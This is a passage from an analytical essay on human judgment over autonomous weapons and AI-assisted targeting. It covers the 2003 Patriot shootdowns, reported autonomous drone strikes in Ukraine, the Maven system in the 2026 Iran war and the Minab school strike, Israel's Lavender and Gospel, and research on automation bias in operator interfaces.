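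The United States told the UN group of experts that a projectile that "selects" a target in this way has not taken over a human decision, because its sensors and programming carry out the intentions of the people who fired it. This argument is convincing for the Javelin and nearly as convincing for the artillery shell. Deveraux writes that each shell released two submunitions on parachutes, which scanned a circle about 150 meters across and fired down at the vehicle they found. The US Army destroyed nearly 50 Iraqi vehicles with these shells in 2003. Someone who fires at such a small patch of ground, knowing that a tank column occupies it, has effectively chosen the tanks.

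The argument becomes weaker as the search area grows. The expected number of civilian vehicles that a weapon would mistake for targets is roughly

search area × civilian vehicles per square kilometer × share that the software misidentifies.

Suppose there is one tractor for every two square kilometers of farmland, and the software mistakes one tractor in a hundred for a tank. The shell scans about 0.018 square kilometers, so on average fewer than one shell in ten thousand would mistake a tractor for a tank. With the same software, a munition that searches 100 square kilometers would pass 50 tractors and mistake one for a tank every two missions, on average.

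American commanders seem to have understood this. The US Navy never fired the anti-ship version of the Tomahawk at an enemy. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, recalled that the Pentagon successfully tested but never fielded the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which would have searched a wide area for vehicles. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or for a longer time.

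Anti-radar missiles can search more widely because few civilian objects transmit like an air defense radar. But the signal identifies a kind of equipment, not necessarily the side that owns it. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a radar lock fired a HARM anti-radar missile at the source, which was an American Patriot radar. The missile hit the radar but injured no one.

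Defensive guns select individual targets automatically because the crew has so little time. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers its last three kilometers in ten seconds. The crew can stop the gun in principle, but they use most of their judgment in deciding when to switch it on. This works at sea because nearly everything that flies fast and low towards a warship is a weapon, so the same decision is right in almost every case. Friendly aircraft are the main exception.

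### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It can recommend a shot to its crew or, in automatic mode, fire by itself. American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in the same war, one with a person's approval and one apparently without it.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the Patriot's own. The Patriot crew checked for a transponder signal identifying it as friendly and received none. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

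The British board of inquiry found several causes. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to use. The crew had trained on generic threats and not on recognizing false alarms. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the air battle. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew believed a wrong classification, whereas the Vincennes crew made their mistake despite correct instrument readings.

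On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre reconstructed the event in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews had kept a form of control by leaving their launchers on standby, which prevented automatic fire, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. Interference between Patriot radars then seems to have produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot, but because the computer was in automatic mode, the system fired.

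In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 war. It found that the systems for telling friend from foe had worked poorly, that the batteries were badly connected to the rest of the air defenses, and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war. Engineers had designed it for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 there were few enemy missiles, and allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters. A system that wrongly shoots down a friendly aircraft once in a million encounters will, on average, shoot down two in two million. A test program is unlikely to reveal an error that rare.

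The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support this. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for decades, blamed a culture that taught them to react quickly and trust the machine. In 2017 he was still warning that, regardless of written procedures, poorly trained crews turn an automated system into a fully automatic one.

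The United States told the UN group that studies of accidents such as these shootdowns show that failures can often result from operator error, and that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent them. Operator error is only part of the explanation. The operators did not cause the overly broad criteria or the false track, and in the first case their training encouraged them to follow the classification. The Pentagon's later rules on testing and understandable interfaces reflect the investigations better than that summary does.

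### Moving judgment to an earlier stage

The errors in the criteria and training occurred long before anyone fired. This somewhat supports the view that the most important human judgments about a weapon come before its use. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides these judgments among developers, commanders and operators.

Developers choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator sees on the screen. A commander decides whether to use the weapon and sets limits on its area, duration and targets. Operators can guide the weapon, watch it and stop it. The essay argues that operators are commonly treated as the main safeguard but in some ways have the least control, because they inherit the earlier choices, may be tired or overloaded, and may face a machine too fast to follow. It also argues that lawyers should be involved from the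 start of development, because otherwise engineers settle legal questions without noticing.

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, reached a similar conclusion from American military operations. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), he argued that focusing on the decision to pull the trigger is too narrow. People who had full control of their weapons still mistook civilians for enemies, and better intelligence and planning could have prevented some of those deaths. His evidence counters the idea that a person at the trigger guarantees safety. But records of civilian deaths mostly cover cases where the last check failed, and contain much less about strikes that a pilot called off at the last moment, so they cannot establish how much that check is worth.

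Deveraux tries to turn early judgment into rules for American commanders. His framework has four pillars:

- **Certification.** Planners and operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions, much as the Army trains the soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes.
- **Authority.** The rank needed to approve a launch would depend on the weapon. A joint task force or division might release one that flies deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release a less controversial one.
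- **Restrictions.** Staff would work through a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and the longest time the weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability.** Units would report and investigate unintended engagements, and the Pentagon might keep a database of them like the one it has for aviation accidents.

The restrictions do most to protect civilians. Deveraux suggests, for example, that policy could forbid using autonomous weapons against people or against wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. He cites Lewis's point that some environments contain few civilians and some targets are easy to tell from civilian objects. But he does not want to limit the weapons to air defenses and tracked vehicles, because this would make them less useful.

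Deveraux's pillar of authority is less satisfactory. He proposes that a lawful planning process, carried out by trained and certified staff, should count as appropriate human judgment. But staff can complete a checklist as reflexively as an officer can approve a target. A signature below "civilian presence: assessed" is evidence that someone filled in the form, but an investigator would still need to know what the staff had learned about the area and whether anything could have led them to refuse.

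Certification can also apply to the weapon itself. In 2019 Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, proposed the "meaningful human certification" that Heller later took up. In her version, a weapon must pass rigorous tests and perform better than people would in similar circumstances. She doubted that computer vision could yet meet that standard against moving targets in uncertain conditions.

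This is more demanding than Deveraux's certificate for operators, because the weapon can fail. Testing the Patriot against typical missiles in an uncrowded sky would have revealed little about how it would perform among thousands of friendly aircraft and several radars that interfered with one another. A certificate therefore has to state the conditions in which it is valid, and someone has to notice when those conditions no longer hold. Software updates raise the same problem, because a new version may perform better on average but worse on the vehicles in a particular valley.

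### Changes after launch

Aircraft software recalculates the risk of a collision throughout the flight and responds as the situation changes. A weapon can respond only to changes that its sensors detect and its software recognizes. It might hold fire on a tank with a bus beside it, if somebody has trained it to look for buses and hold fire. But its sensors can't detect a ceasefire, because an enemy radar transmits in the same way before and after the agreement. Nor can they detect that the enemy's retreat has made a bridge no longer worth destroying. Only people can supply this information, and they can't send it if the weapon has no radio or the enemy is jamming the signal.

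Commanders can reduce this risk by limiting the time. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, one every ten hours on average. The probability that at least one has arrived *t* hours after the commander's last information is

1 − e^(−*t*/10).

This is about 0.3% for an artillery shell that lands after two minutes and 45% for a munition that searches for six hours. Real traffic is not random, and a commander who knows when the market opens can make a better estimate than the formula, but the comparison shows why a time limit is a substantive part of the judgment. The American rule requires a weapon to stop or get new instructions when its time runs out, which helps if the limit is short. If a ceasefire begins in the first hour, a munition with permission to search for six hours will keep searching until the six hours are up.

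A commander who approves attacks on "air defense radars in this region" has judged that such radars are military objectives, which answers the question of distinction for all of them. But proportionality depends on each radar's surroundings and its importance to the battle. If a radar stands beside a clinic that the commander does not know about, he has not weighed the harm to the clinic, even if nothing has changed since he gave his approval.

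Approving a class of targets amounts to judging each attack only if the commander would make the same decision about every object the weapon might select. Missiles approaching a warship usually meet this condition, as do tanks in a small patch of open country that someone has just observed. Radars scattered across a populated region do not, unless planners have studied the places where the radars could be.

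Schwarz and Renic would probably still object, since they think a machine should not apply lethal force even if every decision would be the same. The test covers only whether a person has made an informed decision, not whether a machine may carry it out.

### Reported autonomous drone attacks in Ukraine

The first detailed reports of drones killing people after selecting the final target themselves come from the war in Ukraine. Jamming made such drones attractive because they can keep flying when the operator's signal fails. Until recently, both sides used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of the flight, after an operator had chosen the target.

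The earlier incident is less certain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a June 2026 report, which it treats as unconfirmed, of a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once switched to "Terminator mode". *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants, and quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A manufacturer's account of his own product is weak evidence that it worked as he says. If his account is accurate, the human judgment consisted of deciding that everyone in the chosen area was a lawful target, and the drones could not correct that decision if it was wrong.

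There is better evidence for a Russian attack on a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated it with Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones was transmitting. They contained Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars. One was unencrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain for navigation, and they said its code showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognize. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, but it relies on the same investigation,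 so it is not independent confirmation.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones. How the software chose its target is less certain. Reporters photographed the computers in two unexploded drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian experts interpreted the code, and their country is a party to the war. They may well be right, since Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack.

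According to these experts, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station, and the software picks out a final target there, such as propane tanks. People therefore made the most consequential decision, to send explosives to a gas station in a city. The American definitions do not classify this drone clearly. If the operators selected the tanks at that station as a particular group of targets, it was semi-autonomous, like a missile that locks on after launch. If they specified a type of target and left the drone to find one, it was autonomous.

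Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. By this account, the deaths resulted from a flight error rather than from software mistaking people for tanks. Because the drone had no link to an operator, nobody had a chance to notice the civilians. An operator watching the video might have steered away or called off the attack, but might also have flown into the same building or gone ahead despite the civilians.

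Whether such attacks are a "first" also depends on what one counts. If Scharre's reconstruction is right, a Patriot killed Nathan White in 2003 without anyone approving the shot. What is new in Ukraine is that cheap drones can search for targets on the ground, where civilians live, and that both armies are experimenting with them. Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is testing its own in occupied Crimea.

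### Who answers for errors

The United States denies that delegating functions to a machine creates a gap in responsibility. A computer is not a moral agent, so the commanders and operators who use the weapon remain responsible for it. In 2019 the UN group of experts adopted a similar principle, that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Deveraux).

This assigns responsibility but does not ensure that anyone faces consequences. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law generally requires intent. A commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon that is out of contact kills civilians in a way nobody foresaw. There may also be no video to establish what the drone detected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that places enforceable duties on states and makes the companies that build such weapons liable for them.

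His main example is weaker than he suggests. He writes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia selected a category of target, not a victim, and he asks who intended the deaths. Someone who shells a town does not select a victim either. If the Russian operators knowingly attacked a civilian gas station, the attack was unlawful regardless of how the drone found its target, and investigators could examine the order and the programming. His argument applies better to a commander who sends a tested weapon after tanks, takes reasonable precautions and later learns that it hit a tractor.

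Even then, the law treats autonomous weapons much like others, because it seldom punishes honest mistakes. Ramos accepted responsibility for an order that wounded two of his own men, but that did not mean he had committed a crime. A state must answer for violations by its armed forces even if no court convicts an individual. But with autonomous weapons, more people contribute to a mistake, and each knows less about the others' part in it.

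The loss of the Tornado shows how judgment about a weapon can be divided among many people. Those who wrote the missile criteria were not with the crew in Kuwait. Others had approved the training or sent the battery into action without its communications equipment. Each could hold someone else responsible. In its account of embedded judgment, Just Security accurately describes this division of work and argues that no single actor bears all the responsibility. But when judgment is spread over a weapon's whole life, each contributor may assume that someone else made the important check.

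Deveraux's reporting system would help investigators find the error, and he notes that the Army need not dismiss a commander whenever a mission goes wrong. Such leniency is sensible if the purpose is to learn, since people hide mistakes that would end their careers, but it leaves open who should have prevented the mistake. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand what the weapon can do and accept responsibility for using it in that place. The commander who orders the launch is the obvious candidate, if the developers have disclosed how the weapon fails and the commander has the authority to refuse to use it.

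## What happens to the time that automation saves

A commander needs time to understand a weapon and the place it will strike. Software that speeds up the staff's work can provide this time, but a force can also use it to carry out more strikes. Every force that automates its targeting chooses between these uses, even if nobody calls it a choice.

### A tenfold saving

Suppose ten people work a ten-hour shift, which gives them 6,000 minutes of labor. Preparing a target, by collecting images, reports and coordinates, takes 270 minutes. Reviewing it, by checking whether the object matches its file and who is nearby, takes another 30. The team can therefore handle 20 proposed strikes per shift. New software cuts preparation to 27 minutes. The table excludes the time needed to supervise the software. Including it would lower the review times after automation.

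| Use of the saved time | Proposed strikes per shift | Preparation per strike | Human review per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | 270 minutes | 30 minutes |
| All of it goes into review | 20 | 27 minutes | 273 minutes |
| As many strikes as possible without shortening review | 105 | 27 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Ten times as many strikes | 200 | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |

If the number of strikes stays the same, each one gets nine times as much review time as before, but if there are ten times as many strikes, each gets a tenth as much. The second result does not depend on the numbers in the example. If preparation becomes *k* times faster and the number of strikes also rises *k* times, the same staff have 1/*k* of the original review time for each strike.

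The team can handle five times as many strikes without reviewing them less carefully, but more strikes mean more mistakes even at the same standard of review. Suppose one proposed target in 20 is civilian, and a 30-minute review catches 80% of these errors. The original team then carries out one wrongful strike every five shifts, and the team with 105 targets carries out about one per shift. If a three-minute review catches only 20%, the team with 200 targets carries out eight per shift, which is 40 times the original team's rate from ten times as many proposed strikes.

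A force under missile attack may still have good reason to carry out the extra strikes, since the launchers it destroys can no longer fire at its cities. A force could also keep the number of strikes and the review time unchanged and cut its staff, in the example from ten people to two.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Maven Smart System is the main American tool for saving time in this way. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the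 attack and watch the result. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help users query the data and draft courses of action.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His estimate is rough, but it supports the premise that basic tasks take up most of an analyst's attention. If it is close to right, shifting a tenth of the gathering time to analysis would roughly quadruple the time for analysis.

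CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on the interface, which lets people check the labels that AI has assigned. But being able to check labels is not evidence that people do so, and CSIS offers no measurements of how well they judge.

The best-known figure on Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

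The comparison covers performance and staff, but the conditions were very different. The 2003 cell worked in a war, with an enemy trying to hide and civilians living near the targets. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, so they could not measure how many civilians the faster process would have killed. The two staff figures may also count different kinds of work. The older figure seems to include people who supported the cell from outside, while the newer figure does not appear to include the engineers from at least 21 companies who built and adjusted the software. Even a generous correction for this would leave a large saving in labor.

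The comparison also doesn't measure how often the software was right. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises, so these figures are probably out of date. But they describe roughly the period when 20 people were matching 2,000, and a careful review of each label would have found many errors then.

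Soldiers in the exercises noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to correct it. This is a small example of operators using their attention to improve the machine's results. They could do it because they were still looking at the images themselves.

The corps's leaders also had other priorities. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became. According to Probasco, Army leaders now hope that units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 people made all of these decisions and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. In a passage CSIS quotes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an unnamed official said that language models make targeting five times as fast, on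 top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply and the number of strikes also grows fiftyfold, the 30-minute review in the example shrinks to 36 seconds.

### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total had reached 13,000 after a month. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which would put it in the last row of the table. But CSIS does not give the earlier figure, and software cannot account for the whole increase, because a force also needs aircraft and missiles to carry out the strikes.

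One thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though planners can study fixed sites long before a war begins. After three weeks, American forces were still striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. This later pace is more revealing, because by then staff had to find and prepare new targets while the fighting went on. Kahn and colleagues write that information reportedly reached senior commanders within minutes, when it had once taken hours or days. None of these figures measures how long the commanders then spent on that information.

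On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reports. As of June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians, though it said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Several news organizations have cited American officials who confirmed that US forces were involved.

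The school's building had once been part of the base. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show new, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. For about ten years before the strike, anyone who compared old and new images could have seen that the site had changed.

Press reports offer three explanations, which O'Connor lists as outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

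The evidence is strongest for outdated intelligence, and people who disagree about the rest accept it. American records still listed the building as military. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, describes flaws in the Defense Intelligence Agency's target databases and a delayed move to a newer database. It also reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school.

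Three people told CNN that US officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before the Minab school strike. The platform that staff used to develop targets contained alerts for this purpose, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is correct, the software prompted staff to recheck the intelligence, and they or their superiors decided not to spend the time.

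Over-reliance on AI has less support as a cause. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists it among the causes that Pentagon investigators found, but sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor adds that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite images with earlier ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. People who ignore a system's alerts are not simply deferring to it, but they could still have trusted the target list too much while disregarding the alerts attached to it.

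Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to the same Outlook India report. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that the AI systems mostly did what their programmers intended. Both statements may be true, since a platform that quickly delivers a ten-year-old label to a commander has not malfunctioned. But that speed makes the old label more dangerous if nobody uses the time saved to check it.

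The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Lawmakers told reporters that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. An official told reporters that the failures went back years and through several layers of the organization, and needed further examination. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell who saw the alerts, how long the reviewers had, or what Maven displayed about the building.

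The duty to verify targets applies however the error arose. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. This argument is strong for a fixed site in a war whose starting date the attackers chose. If rechecking one target takes half an hour, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day.

### Lavender and Gospel

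Two decision-support systems that Israel's army used in Gaza raise the same question on a larger scale. Gospel proposed buildings and other structures as targets. According to the best-known account, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described both systems in investigations for +972 Magazine and Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024.

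Gospel is a clear example of saved time being used to produce more targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that with the machine it produced 100 in a single day, about half of which were attacked. Some of the increase reflects the difference between peace and war, since he was describing the fighting of May 2021, but he still presented the number of targets as the achievement.

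For the article on Lavender, Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying data, after checks on a sample suggested that roughly 90% of its identifications were right. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant and far more for a senior commander. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, repeats the main figures and describes the approvals as often little more than a rubber stamp.

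The army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were likely incorrect. Citing a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted.

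Much of this dispute is about who made which decision. On Abraham's account, the software calculated a score for each person, and commanders decided how high a score had to be to make someone a target, how much checking an officer had to do, and how many civilians a strike could kill (20 for one junior fighter). Raising the required score would have shortened the list and probably reduced the share of errors on it. If a tenth of the identifications on a list of 37,000 were wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and whoever approved the list after seeing the sample results accepted about that many errors.

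The explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer therefore shifts responsibility towards commanders, but it does not rule out very short reviews. A commander who has decided that 90% accuracy is good enough has little reason to order officers to look for the 10% of targets that are wrong. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a target is a woman, but not that a man shares a name or a phone with a militant. The officer would then have approved targets reflexively because of his orders, which fits the experiments in which Israeli military personnel showed no sign of automation bias.

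If the army is right that analysts examined every target independently, the accepted error rate and the number of civilian deaths permitted matter more than the 20 seconds. Both sources are imperfect, since the officers are unnamed and the army is defending its conduct. But neither account gives much support to the argument that automation improves judgment, because neither includes evidence that officers considered each target more carefully than before the software arrived.

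### Pressure for speed or a choice of tempo

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks speed has become a goal in itself. He told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He thinks mistakes are certain because so little time is left for review, and that a single design flaw can have outsized effects because militaries rely so heavily on the software to combine intelligence.

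A good deal of evidence supports him. Kurilla measured efficiency, the Army wants 1,000 decisions an hour, and Kochavi boasted of 100 targets a day. In US Air Force experiments, a team that saved time used at least some of it to complete more taskings. Organizations can easily count strikes, but they have no comparable number for the doubts a reviewer resolved. So an officer who clears 80 targets in an hour looks more productive than one who clears ten, even if the second has prevented an atrocity.

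The opposing view is that commanders choose the tempo and could choose a different one with the same software. Maven does not require anyone to strike 1,000 targets in a day. If officers in Gaza did approve targets in 20 seconds, a lack of time did not force them to. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 200 hours, and reviewing them for five minutes each takes about 3,100. Thirty officers working ten hours a day could do the longer review in less than two weeks. Five minutes might still be far too little to decide whether a man should die, but the army could have spent 15 times as long on each person.

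Commanders have the least choice about speed when the target can move or shoot. A missile launcher on a truck may leave before anyone has finished checking it. Commanders also face pressure to act quickly when the enemy has similar software. But these reasons for speed do not apply to most buildings. A disused barracks will probably still be there next week, and a delay matters mainly if the people or equipment inside will leave. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. A slower campaign would have finished the fixed targets on that list somewhat later, with more time to find the ones that did not belong on it.

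The view that tempo is a choice is right about what the technology permits, but Feldstein is closer to the truth about what commanders have done with it so far, at least in Iran and Gaza. The American claim that automation frees people to judge better therefore holds only if someone with authority limits the number of strikes or sets a minimum standard of review, and keeps to that limit or standard when more targets are waiting. A limit on strikes alone would not be enough, because commanders can also use the time saved to cut staff, as the 18th Airborne Corps's 20-person cell shows.

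If a force had spent its saved time on protecting civilians, we would expect longer reviews after automation and fewer civilian deaths per strike against similar targets. The CSIS account of Maven includes neither measure. The closest evidence comes from the soldiers who corrected the algorithm in changing weather, but they were firing at practice targets.

Targeting experts have suggested using automation to check target lists against public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person, according to The Decoder. This would cost little and might have caught the school in Minab. It would also produce more alerts, and officials in that case had reportedly ignored the alerts they already had. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir has begun to emphasize civilian protection in its marketing, but that is not evidence that any force uses its software that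 way.

Larry Lewis, the analyst who found that full human control had not prevented mistaken strikes, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often began with false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can spread such assumptions faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Such checks would also help show how forces use the time they save. Reporters investigate strikes that kill children but rarely hear about strikes that an analyst stopped after looking for another half-hour, so such successes may exist without appearing in any public account. A force that recorded its cancelled strikes and the minutes spent on each review could show how common these successes are.

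## Interfaces, procedures and training that keep operators judging

A force that sets aside time for review must also decide what the operator does with it. It may ask the operator to choose among several targets, approve or refuse a single one, or veto an attack that will otherwise go ahead. These tasks encourage different amounts of thought.

### Choosing, approving and vetoing

Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* ranks these arrangements on a scale adapted from research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and his ideal is the strict standard it proposed in 2014.

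| Level | Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | No attack | Acceptable if the person deliberates about each |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | No attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | The attack goes ahead | Unacceptable |
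| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | The attack goes ahead | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation, which stress and haste easily disrupt. People thinking automatically tend to jump to confident answers, invent intentions, accept suggestions and ignore missing evidence. They can mistake rakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or miss that a man firing a gun may be shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that scientists dispute whether the mind divides so neatly, but Sharkey's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people check less when hurried.

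Choosing from a list gives an operator some reason to compare the targets. Sharkey warns that ranking the list may weaken that reason, because a busy operator will tend to pick the top target. If the force plans to strike every target on the list, the operator decides only the order.

Sharkey rejects approval mainly because of an experiment by Mary Cummings on directing Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. This is good evidence of a danger, but it does not justify rejecting every approval procedure, because an officer who studies one proposed target for a day before approving it deliberates more than one who picks ten from a list in ten minutes.

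His case against the veto is stronger, because a veto system lets attacks go ahead on targets that nobody has examined. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and the operator has time to examine 60 and catches 80% of the errors among those. If each attack needs approval, the other 40 wait, and about one wrongful strike goes ahead. If attacks proceed unless vetoed, the 40 go ahead too, and there are about five wrongful strikes. Requiring approval loses this advantage if the operator approves the last 40 without examining them to clear the queue. It also delays attacks on real targets, which make up 36 of the 40. The delay may matter little if the target is a disused barracks, but a ship cannot wait to shoot down an approaching missile.

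Sharkey blames the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, which he dates to 2004, on operators having to veto quickly. Puscas likewise writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 study for UNIDIR, that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. But the crew that shot down the British Tornado approved the shot, so that case is better evidence against hurried approval than against hurried vetoes.

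### Deciding before the advice appears

Other remedies keep the operator's formal task the same but try to change how the operator does it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Its main conclusion is that explaining a recommendation often fails to prevent over-reliance, while getting people to check it helps. Eleven of the experiments came from healthcare and about half a dozen used defense tasks, such as managing simulated drones. The review describes none with working weapons crews and does not calculate an average effect.

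One way to keep operators judging is to hide the machine's advice until they have made their own decision. An officer who has already recorded a vehicle as a water tanker will notice if the software labels it a missile launcher, and has a reason to look again. If she sees the software's label first, she may look only for features that fit it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar measures on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer first, click to request them, or wait 30 seconds for them.

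| Result for picking out the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after an answer, a click or a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The delays made people follow wrong advice less often, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall scores were almost the same with and without the delays, so the delays must also have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that they answered about 67% of those questions correctly, against 72% when the advice appeared at once. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is best.

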